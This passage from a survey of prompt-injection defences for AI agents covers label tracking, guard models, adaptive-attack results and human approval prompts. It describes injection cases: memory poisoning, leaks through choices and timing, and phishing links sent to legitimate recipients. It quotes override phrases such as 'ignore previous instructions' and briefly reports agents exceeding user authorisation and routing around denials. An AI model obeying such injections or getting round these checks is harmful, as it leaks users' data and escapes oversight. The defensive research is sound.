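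In the running example, an early fence would also stop the agent from sending the summary. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same fence and cannot send it either. Even an agent whose monitor refuses every call counts as relatively secure. A developer could give the agent a separate sending tool for each recipient and fence all of them except the manager's, but the theorem would then no longer cover injections that make the agent write to the manager.

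An agent that handles one email after another needs its tools back for each new task. As with Meta's one-way switch, the monitor can restore them safely only in a new session that starts without the earlier untrusted text.

### What the machine-checked proofs leave out

The proof checker Isabelle verified the fence theorem, along with proofs that particular defences do or do not hold in 25 small example agents. The theorem therefore holds for Dongol's mathematical model of an agent, but whether it applies to a real product depends on how closely the product matches that model. The product must send every tool call and untrusted read through the monitor, ensure that refused calls have no effect an attacker can see, and clear everything the language model retained when a new session starts.

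The proofs' biggest omission is the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each call as it goes. The proofs compare an agent with a reference agent that has to run the same plan, so they cover only agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text.

The proofs also cover only leaks, so an injection that makes an agent delete files without revealing anything can pass the test. Dongol also leaves out planner mistakes, multi-agent systems, and tools whose replies depend on the agent's request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

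### Labels for shell commands

Label checks are straightforward when a tool's effects are known in advance, as with sending an email. But a coding agent usually works through a shell, where one command can start several programs, read hundreds of files and contact unknown servers. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) tracks labels while the command runs instead of trying to predict its effects.

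1. Flowsh starts each command in a sandbox with the label of the agent's context.
2. When the command opens a file or connects to a server, Flowsh joins the label of that source to the command's label.
3. Before a network request leaves the machine, Flowsh checks whether the destination may receive data with the current label. It has to check first because nobody can recall a request once it has left.
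4. Flowsh holds file changes in a temporary layer. When the command finishes, it applies them if the policy allows, and otherwise asks the user.
5. Flowsh stores a label with every changed file, so a later session cannot mistake untrusted text for trusted text just because it came from the user's own disk.

In the main example for Flowsh, a user asks an agent to find related work on a topic and compare it with a confidential design document. One downloaded paper contains an instruction to install a comparison tool, which would send the document to an attacker. A permissive sandbox allows this, while a strict one blocks the downloads or access to the document, which prevents the comparison. Flowsh lets the agent do the research and asks the user only about installing and running the tool.

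Flowsh is deliberately cautious, which causes some false alarms. It treats a file as read as soon as a command opens it. If a command writes one file and then reads another, Flowsh still applies the second file's label to the first. It normally gives all data from a server the same label, even on a site like GitHub, where trusted colleagues and strangers both post.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh made 5.8 times fewer approval requests per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its completion rate was also lower, by 7.9 percentage points on office-style work and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench. None of the attacks succeeded in 19 cases where nobody was available to give approval, even when the attacker fully controlled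 the model's output after the injection.

### Labels inside a web page

A web page often mixes the site's own buttons with text from strangers. Kolluri and colleagues labelled the two separately on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites from WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a browser. They let the planner see the buttons and text boxes but hid posts and issue descriptions in variables.

Injections diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model, but never diverted the agent with labels. That agent also completed at least as many of the user's tasks as the ordinary agent, because the injections did not distract it. But the tasks were easy to protect, because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, and the planner could do both without reading what strangers had written.

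### Checking the source of each argument

Hiding text is a poor fit for tasks in which the agent has to read an email to know what to do next. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, a paper by some of the researchers behind AutoDojo, let the agent read everything and choose its own steps. Their system checks the source of the values that matter most, such as the recipient of a payment. It accepts such a value from up to three kinds of source:

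- the user's request, or the user's own account identity
- content from an authenticated source that the user named, such as an email whose verified sender is Alice
- protected records of the user's own actions, such as past orders

Before the task starts, a language model reads the request and decides which of these sources each sensitive argument may come from. The model is never given untrusted text. When the agent later requests a call, ordinary software checks whether the exact value appears in an accepted source. In the running example, the stranger's address appears only in the stranger's email, so ROPE blocks the call. Rewording the injection does not change that decision, because the check does not consider the wording.

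Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, the benchmark whose tasks all require a change of plan. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, ROPE cut the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence, 36.7% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks did little better than the standard ones.

These results depended on a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to choose the accepted sources. With three cheaper models in that role, attacks succeeded 1.6% to 5.8% of the time. Ma and colleagues brought this rate back to zero by forbidding those models to loosen the default rules, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks.

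ROPE also refuses some legitimate requests. In one test, a user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The company's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker might have altered, so ROPE blocked the payment. ROPE had refused a call in 96 of the attack-free runs that failed, and this kind of problem accounted for 83 of them.

### When the first label is wrong

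All these systems depend on correct labels at the start. If someone marks a stranger's text as trusted, the checks will treat an injection in it as legitimate.

Benchmarks barely test how well data is labelled. To get a clear baseline in their AgentDojo experiments, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data can't know which fields future attacks will use. Their confidentiality labels are also estimates, since an email may have reached more people than its recipient list shows. They mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted if a classifier finds no injection in it, but the security guarantee would then depend on the classifier.

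An example configuration for Flowsh marks everything from package repositories as trusted, which avoids many approval requests when programmers install software. But strangers can publish packages on some of those repositories, so the label can be wrong.

An agent's memory is easy to mislabel as trusted because it seems to belong to the user. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could make ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. Later conversations loaded the instruction, which made ChatGPT send the user's messages to the attacker through image addresses. In Dongol's model of this attack, a fence restores the agent's tools in each new session without treating the loaded memory as untrusted. The attack fails in the model if the fence treats that memory as untrusted.

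### Leaks through choices, errors and timing

Labels follow data as it moves, but a secret can also leak through what an agent chooses to do. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent asks an isolated model a question about private notes and a stranger's email, then sends the stranger "1" or "0" depending on the answer. Both digits are public, so each message passes the label check. But an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, so the stranger learns something about them from the digit.

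FIDES's formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, does not rule out leaks of this kind. Costa and colleagues accept this because a complete ban would stop an agent from doing almost anything visible to outsiders after reading a secret. CaMeL's strict mode also labels the conditions behind each choice, which should prevent these leaks, but Dongol has not modelled that mode.

Refusals can reveal secrets too. Suppose a private setting determines whether an agent may use an internal tool, and an injection makes the agent try it. If the attacker can see an error message when the monitor refuses the call, they learn the setting, so monitors should keep the details of refused calls away from outsiders.

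An agent can send information to an attacker even when it only reads web pages. The attacker can inject an instruction to open one of two pages on their server, depending on a secret, and then check the server's log to see which page the agent opened. Flowsh therefore treats every network request as a way to send data, including requests that only fetch a page. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents that were only allowed to read the web wrote to a public wiki and used it to communicate with each other.

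Timing is harder to control. Costa and colleagues exclude it from FIDES's guarantee, along with the size of network messages. Dongol shows that a defence can hold against an attacker who sees only the agent's messages but fail against one who also knows when each was sent. None of these papers measures how much an attacker could learn from the timing of a real agent's messages.

### Harmful text that triggers no action

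Some injections need no tool call, such as an AgentDojo attack that makes a travel agent recommend a particular hotel in its reply. Costa and colleagues do not count attacks that change only the text of a reply, and ROPE does not check replies. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, 23 worked by changing what the agent told the user.

Another 21 put harmful content in a message to a legitimate recipient. In one, a user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The article contained an instruction to send Alice a phishing link, and the agent sent it in a separate message. ROPE allowed that message because the user had named Alice as the recipient and a message can contain any text. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive value to be filled in from text that an attacker could write.

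An injection can distort the summary for the manager, just as it can distort the schedule emailed to the boss under a fixed plan, and FIDES would still send the summary. A stricter policy could require the body of the email to be trusted, but then the agent could no longer summarise mail from outsiders. FIDES keeps the untrusted label on such text, so an email program could display a warning beside it, but the manager would still have to decide whether to believe the summary.

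## Defences that rely on a model's judgement

The manager cannot tell from an "untrusted" label whether a summary is accurate. Someone has to compare the summary with the emails and understand both. Labels and fixed rules cannot make this comparison, but a language model can attempt it. Google's second layer of defence therefore uses models to judge what the agent reads, what it produces and what it plans to do.

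Díaz and colleagues argue that models can recognise subtler and faster-changing attacks than fixed rules can. Suppose a company blocks every email containing "ignore previous instructions". An attacker can write "disregard what you were told earlier", make the same request in Portuguese, or present it as a notice from the IT department. The company would need a new rule for each version. A model that has learned what these messages have in common may recognise one that nobody anticipated. Díaz and colleagues do not expect models to catch every attack, but they think models make attacks much harder and more expensive.

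### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the agent's own model before anyone uses it.

1. Developers take ordinary tasks, such as summarising an email, and plant injections in the text the model will read.
2. They specify the response they want. Usually the model should complete the user's task and ignore the injection, though developers can also train it to flag the text.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more likely.

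The finished model takes the same inputs as before and needs no extra software when it runs.

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions several ways to train a model to respond correctly to injections. One teaches the model an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message outranks the user and both outrank text from third parties. SecAlign uses preferences between responses to train the model to favour doing the user's task over obeying the injection. SecOPD gives a "teacher" model a copy of the task without the injection, and trains the agent's model to respond to the poisoned copy as the teacher would to the clean one.

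If every injection in a model's training examples changes the subject abruptly, the model may learn to ignore abrupt changes of subject but still obey injections that stay on topic. To address this problem, Gong and colleagues proposed LocalAlign, a training method whose examples include injections that ask for something very close to a legitimate answer.

Training can also make a model ignore instructions it needs to follow to complete its task. In one AgentDyn task, the agent must follow an instruction to log in before it can make a purchase, so an agent that ignored every instruction on a web page could not complete it.

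### Marking untrusted text

Adversarial training often relies on delimiters or role tags that show the model which text is untrusted. Developers who cannot retrain a model can still mark untrusted text, a technique called spotlighting. Ordinary software alters the text before the model reads it, and the system message explains what the alteration means.

The simplest version puts a marker before and after each email and tells the model not to follow instructions between the markers. If the marker is a random string, an attacker cannot guess it to fake the end of the email. Another version inserts an unusual character between all the words to mark the whole text. A third converts the email into a code such as Base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Encoded text no longer looks like an instruction, but the model has to decode it, and weaker models make mistakes.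 A related technique, sandwiching, leaves the email unchanged and repeats the user's request after it.

The software applies these marks whatever the email contains, but the model may not follow them. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can influence the model more than its role tag. In some of their tests, Gong and colleagues marked a document by supplying it as a tool result and told the model in the system message that tool data was untrusted. Injections that stayed close to the user's task still worked on every model they tested.

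### Guard models

A guard model, usually smaller than the agent's own model, reads a passage and scores how likely the passage is to be an attack. The surrounding software compares the score with a threshold, then passes the text on, removes it or stops the task.

In the running example, a guard on the agent's inputs would read the stranger's email before the agent did. It would probably detect "ignore previous instructions", but would be more likely to miss "please copy the latest message to our records address", because real colleagues write sentences like that. A guard on the agent's outputs would read the message the agent was about to send, and might detect private mail going to an unknown address even if the injection had looked harmless.

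Lowering a guard's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate text. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails a day and ten contain injections. A guard that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will flag nine malicious emails and about 100 legitimate ones. If the software deletes whatever the guard flags, the company loses about 100 legitimate emails a day. If staff check the flagged emails instead, more than nine in ten will be false alarms.

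AUC, the usual measure of a detector, does not reveal this problem. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, so a detector can have a perfect AUC of 1 on one dataset and still have a threshold that fails on another. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, a detector that had a perfect AUC on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another dataset.

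A guard model can also be vulnerable to prompt injection. Narisetty and colleagues cite a warning about this from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. An attacker who expects a guard can write text meant to manipulate both the guard and the model it protects.

### Predicting how a plan will end

Díaz and colleagues also suggest using a model to read the agent's plan and estimate the probability that it will lead to an undesirable outcome. The software can then send a risky plan to a person for review or apply stricter rules to it.

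In the running example, a plan to search for project emails and send a summary to the manager should get a low estimate. A plan to forward the top email in the mailbox to a stranger should get a high one, even if an input guard did not flag the stranger's message. Prediction might also catch accidents, such as the email to the wrong Mike, if the plan looks odd.

Developers have to decide how much the predicting model reads. If it reads the stranger's email, the attacker can try to influence its estimate. Developers can keep web content away from it, as Google does with a critic model in its Chrome browser, but then it may lack the information that led the agent to choose an action. For example, if the user told the agent to "do what Alice asks in her email", the model could not judge the resulting payment without seeing that email.

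An agent that chooses each step as it goes has no complete plan to examine, so the model must judge one tool call at a time and may miss a harmful combination of calls. Díaz and colleagues do not report how accurately any model makes these judgements.

### Why a low score on fixed attacks says little

Most benchmarks use a list of injections written before the defence existed. A filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" would get a perfect score if every injection on the list contained that phrase. That score would be nearly useless for predicting how well the filter stops an attacker who can rephrase.

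Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, defeated twelve published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. The originally reported rates were near zero for most of the twelve.

They cite a separate study with similar results for two trained defences, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only in a reserved part of its input. Adaptive attacks succeeded against StruQ almost every time on one dataset and at least 80% of the time on another. Against SecAlign, they succeeded 88% and 46% of the time. Some defences can be broken with less effort, using attacks that are already public. Such attacks succeeded against the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 68% of the time on one dataset and 75% on another.

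Narisetty and colleagues conclude that no amount of training or filtering can guarantee that a model will refuse an injection. They still accept that some such defences let few ordinary attacks succeed and are worth having as one layer of several.

Fixed attack sets remain useful for checking that a repair still works. Google reruns old attacks for this purpose and tests variations on them. It also employs red teams, who simulate attacks, and pays outside researchers who find weaknesses.

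Most tests of rule-based defences have also used fixed attacks, with Progent's small adaptive test an exception. Narisetty and colleagues hypothesise that rules are harder to attack, because the attacker has to cause harm through an action the policy allows.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can usually try more than once. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, in coding environments. Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

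If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The measured rates are lower than independent attempts would produce, so the attempts must be correlated. The most likely reason is that some test cases are much harder to break than others. Attackers break the easy ones early, which leaves the hard ones for later attempts. Of the cases that survived ten attempts, the attackers broke about 44% in the next ninety, but they would have broken nearly 99% if each attempt had a constant 4.7% chance of success.

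Correlation helps the defender less than this may suggest. A 63% chance of a breach is still very high, and an attacker who can send a hundred emails at almost no cost has little reason to stop at one. An attacker may also not care whose agent they compromise. If they send one email to each of 1,000 people and the average success rate is 4.7%, they can expect 47 successes, whether or not the outcomes are correlated.

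A defence can reduce this advantage by making failed attempts visible. If a guard model blocks the first injection and alerts the company, someone can block the sender before the hundredth attempt. A model that ignores an injection without reporting it protects the user from that attempt but leaves the sender free to try again, which is a reason to train models to flag attacks as well as ignore them.

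### What developers report for newer models

AI companies publish prompt injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 both have a section on prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the Anthropic card. Results for slightly older models show how much the figures depend on the test.

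According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Readers would conclude that Anthropic had solved the problem if they saw only the coding result, or that the model was worse than Opus 4.5 if they saw only the graphical interface results.

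| Model | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 4.7% at one attempt, 63.0% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
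| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 97.13% resisted |

The clearest sign of progress is that attacks succeeded about a fifth as often against Claude Fable 5 as against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog citing Anthropic's June 2026 system card. The rate for Fable 5 was 0.41%, with 200 attempts at each test scenario. The risk to a user depends on how Anthropic counted. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts at one target would have about a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the risk is far lower.

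According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means that 0.01% of the direct attacks and 2.87% of the indirect ones succeeded. Cross considers the indirect result more important for agents because they spend much of their time reading other people's text. Comparing the 2.87% with Fable 5's 0.41% does not show which model is more resistant, because the two companies used different attacks.

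Even one company's results can be hard to compare across releases. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injections better than Sonnet 4.6, but it based that judgement partly on a new benchmark. Developers have good reason to replace a test once models pass it easily, but scores from the old and new tests are not directly comparable.

Outside tests can find weaknesses that established benchmarks miss. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is an AI security company, so it has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses. If its claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon was still vulnerable despite resisting every attack in the other benchmarks.

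Newer models resist many attacks that worked a year earlier, especially in coding, but the published figures do not show how much the risk to an ordinary user has fallen. Narisetty and colleagues note that OpenAI has said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### Injections that stay close to the task

Google's case for model judgement depends on a model's ability to tell what belongs in a task. This is fairly easy when an email about a project contains an instruction to forward private mail. It is harder when the injected instruction resembles what the user wants.

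Gong and colleagues built a benchmark, NTBench, from injections of this kind. In their example, a user asks for a public announcement of a workshop, based on planning notes but without private contact details. The notes list a 10 a.m. start. An ordinary test injection might tell the model to print "HACKED" instead of the announcement. A near-target injection tells it to write the announcement but give the start time as 11 a.m., or to include the organiser's private phone number.

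They constructed the attacks as follows.

1. They started with a correct response to an existing task. For an agent, this was the correct next tool call or reply.
2. A language model proposed altered versions of that response, each with an instruction that might produce it. One set aimed for errors and the other for harm.
3. Automated checks removed altered versions that were still acceptable. Human experts then reviewed a sample of 600 and agreed that 87% to 98% were wrong or harmful, depending on the category.
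4. The researchers planted the instructions in text the model would read, and counted a success only if the model did what the injection asked and had not done the same thing without it.

Every model faced the same attacks, and none of the attacks were adapted to a particular model. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded against agents on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. "Ordinary" means each benchmark's own injections.

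| Model | AgentDojo: ordinary | AgentDojo: error | AgentDojo: harm | AgentDyn: ordinary | AgentDyn: error | AgentDyn: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 11.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 21.1% |
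| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 43.4% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |

Near-target injections succeeded more often than ordinary ones against every model tested. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded at similar rates against GPT-5.6 Sol (2.3%) and Claude Opus 5 (1.5%), but injections aimed at errors succeeded more than four times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5.

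Meta-SecAlign-70B is the most informative case because its developers trained it specifically to resist injection. On tasks that involved only reading and writing, 3.2% of ordinary injections succeeded against it, compared with 18.4% of injections aimed at harm and 36.7% of those aimed at errors. Its training evidently worked better against requests that abandoned the user's task than against requests that altered it. The gap was even larger for GPT-5.6 Sol when it had to write the next line of a program. No ordinary injection worked, but 49.5% of the attacks aimed at harm did. One such attack was an instruction to turn off a check on a server's identity.

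Some of the errors would do little damage. In one banking task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50, and the injected instructions would start it a day late or raise the amount to 51. Other errors are serious. An agent asked to star (bookmark) a code repository received an instruction to delete it first.

The comparison with ordinary injections is also somewhat uneven, because an ordinary attack counted as a success only if it changed the simulated environment as intended, whereas a near-target attack usually needed only the right tool call. The agents ran without guard models or other added defences, and with the models' reasoning switched off or set low, so a complete product might do better. The results also do not show that an attacker with a fixed aim, such as moving money to their own account, would gain by staying close to the task, since a near-target attacker accepts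 whatever harm the task makes easy.

A guard model would face the same difficulty as the agent, because "give the start time as 11 a.m." looks like an ordinary note from an organiser. A fixed rule can stop some of these attacks if someone has anticipated them. For example, a rule that recurring payments must match earlier amounts would block the payment of 51. But no rule can check the announced time unless the software has a trustworthy record of when the workshop starts.

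## Asking a person to approve

Users often know things that neither a fixed rule nor a model can find out, such as when a workshop they are organising starts, which Mike they meant, or whether they were expecting an invoice. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft's researchers therefore all fall back on asking a person when software cannot determine whether an action is safe.

### Which actions need confirmation

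Díaz and colleagues give three examples of critical or irreversible actions that need a controller's confirmation: deleting large amounts of data, authorising a significant payment and changing security settings. An attacker may exploit a changed security setting before anyone notices, even though the setting is easy to change back.

OpenAI gives companies a broader list, advising an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Meta's Rule of Two would require approval or another reliable check before the agent in the running example emailed its summary, because that agent has all three properties. Google's three examples do not cover that email, though a company could write a rule to cover it.

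Human oversight graded by risk was among the most repeated requests in comments to NIST on agent security, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. Users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

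Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

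The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than real developers. But the stakes were the same throughout, so they cannot easily explain the decline. Anthropic also had a product to justify, because it was replacing most prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Constant prompts also encourage people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less governed alternatives.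 An employee who switches to a personal agent avoids the company's other rules as well as its prompts.

Past approvals are also a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. Software that treated repeated approval as a sign of growing trust could start allowing actions the user had never really considered.

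A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice. Software blocks these proposals before they take effect. If reviewers approve proposals as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings are meant to allow.

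### Deciding in advance

Users could avoid some prompts by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

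People who had to decide on every action approved an average of 40.3% of the seven actions. Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Of this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions it was asked about. The share of unrequested actions it blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among the people who decided every time.

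The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the second group later, without random assignment, and its members saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask". Even so, the result counts against the assumption that people examine each request more carefully when they receive fewer.

### What the prompt shows

Even a careful reviewer can approve an attack if the approval prompt leaves out the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

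*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the raw rows.

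They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed each volunteer one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
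| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This information came from software that tracked which files the agent had used to make other files.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, with an estimated reduction of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the shortest one, which would matter to someone who faces dozens a day. Real reviewers see attacks much less often than these volunteers did, so they may be less alert.

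OpenAI likewise wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action, so that deleting a file with a backup would look different from deleting the only copy.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval can cover a single tool call, a whole plan or an expansion of the agent's permissions, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sets out. Some systems also let the person edit a call before approving it. Two examples in Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* show why the scope of an approval matters.

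In both examples, Alice's agent repeatedly reads an email, takes a reply that Alice has approved and sends it. The agent's memory also contains private data that the plan never sends. In the first example, Tool Approval, each approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains.

1. An attacker emails the agent an instruction to send the private data.
2. Alice approves a harmless reply.
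3. Before the agent sends that reply, the model obeys the attacker and requests a call that would send the private data.
4. The monitor finds an unused approval and allows the call. The attacker receives the data.
5. The agent tries to send Alice's reply, but the injected call has used up the approval, so the monitor refuses.

In the second example, Call Approval, Alice approves the exact arguments of the call. The private data in the injected call does not match the reply she approved, so the monitor refuses that call and the agent sends the reply as planned.

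The one exception is when the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply. The injected call then matches the approval, so the monitor allows it and refuses the planned call. The attacker receives the same single message as before, but one step early. Dongol proves that someone who sees only the agent's messages learns nothing from this, but someone who can also time its steps learns whether the private data equals the reply. In practice, this yes-or-no answer about one possible value reveals far less than Tool Approval does.

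Exact approval protects Alice only if the approved call is the one that runs. Hossain and colleagues therefore want the software to check again if any argument changes after the review.

Software that infers consent from earlier remarks can make a mistake similar to Tool Approval. In Anthropic's tests, its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's earlier remarks as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorised the agent to overwrite the repository's history.

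Refusals, like approvals, vary in scope. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a user denies a request. This is useful if the user objected only to that route, perhaps because it involved sensitive data. If the user objected to the aim itself, refusing one specific call may not stop the agent from pursuing that aim another way.

### HITL load and TCR@k

Exact approval for every consequential action produces many prompts. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues proposed judging defences partly by how many prompts they make unnecessary. An agent with trust and secrecy labels can make any call its policy allows and ask a person only about the rest.

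They define two measures of autonomy. Suppose an agent attempts *n* tasks. Let *τᵢ* be the sequence of tool calls it makes on task *i*, and *v(τᵢ)* the number of those calls that violate the policy and so need a person's approval.

HITL load (from "human in the loop") is the total number of interventions across the tasks the agent completes:

*HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ)*, where the sum covers only completed tasks

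TCR@k, the task completion rate with at most *k* interventions, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than *k* interventions per task:

*TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n*

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, which need zero, one and three approvals, and fails the fourth. Its HITL load is 4. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@3 is 75%. TCR@∞, which allows unlimited approvals, is also 75%, because the fourth task would fail even with more approvals.

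Kolluri and colleagues exclude failed tasks from HITL load because the agent often repeated blocked actions without making progress, and they expect a person would have stopped it. An agent can therefore reduce its load by failing more tasks, so HITL load needs to be read alongside the task success rate.

### An unequal comparison

According to Kolluri and colleagues, earlier studies overstated how much defences reduce task completion. The studies compared TCR@0 for defended agents, which got no human help when the policy blocked a call, with TCR@∞ for undefended agents, which in effect had a person approving every call.

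Defended and undefended agents should be compared with the same access to human approvals. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, FIDES completed 50.1% of tasks without approvals, and the undefended agent completed 24.3%. With unlimited approvals, they completed 64.3% and 62.5%. FIDES appears about 12 percentage points worse only if its result without approvals is compared with the undefended agent's result with unlimited approvals.

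This argument assumes that the undefended agent would ask for approval before every consequential action. That is reasonable for a company that insists on approval. But a user who has switched off the prompts gets the 62.5% without interruptions, though also without protection, and would experience the defence as a loss.

Label checks replace approval as a protection against attacks, but they do not detect a model's misunderstandings, as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge. A company that asks users for confirmation partly to catch emails addressed to the wrong Mike would still need to ask.

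### Endorsing one email or approving ten actions

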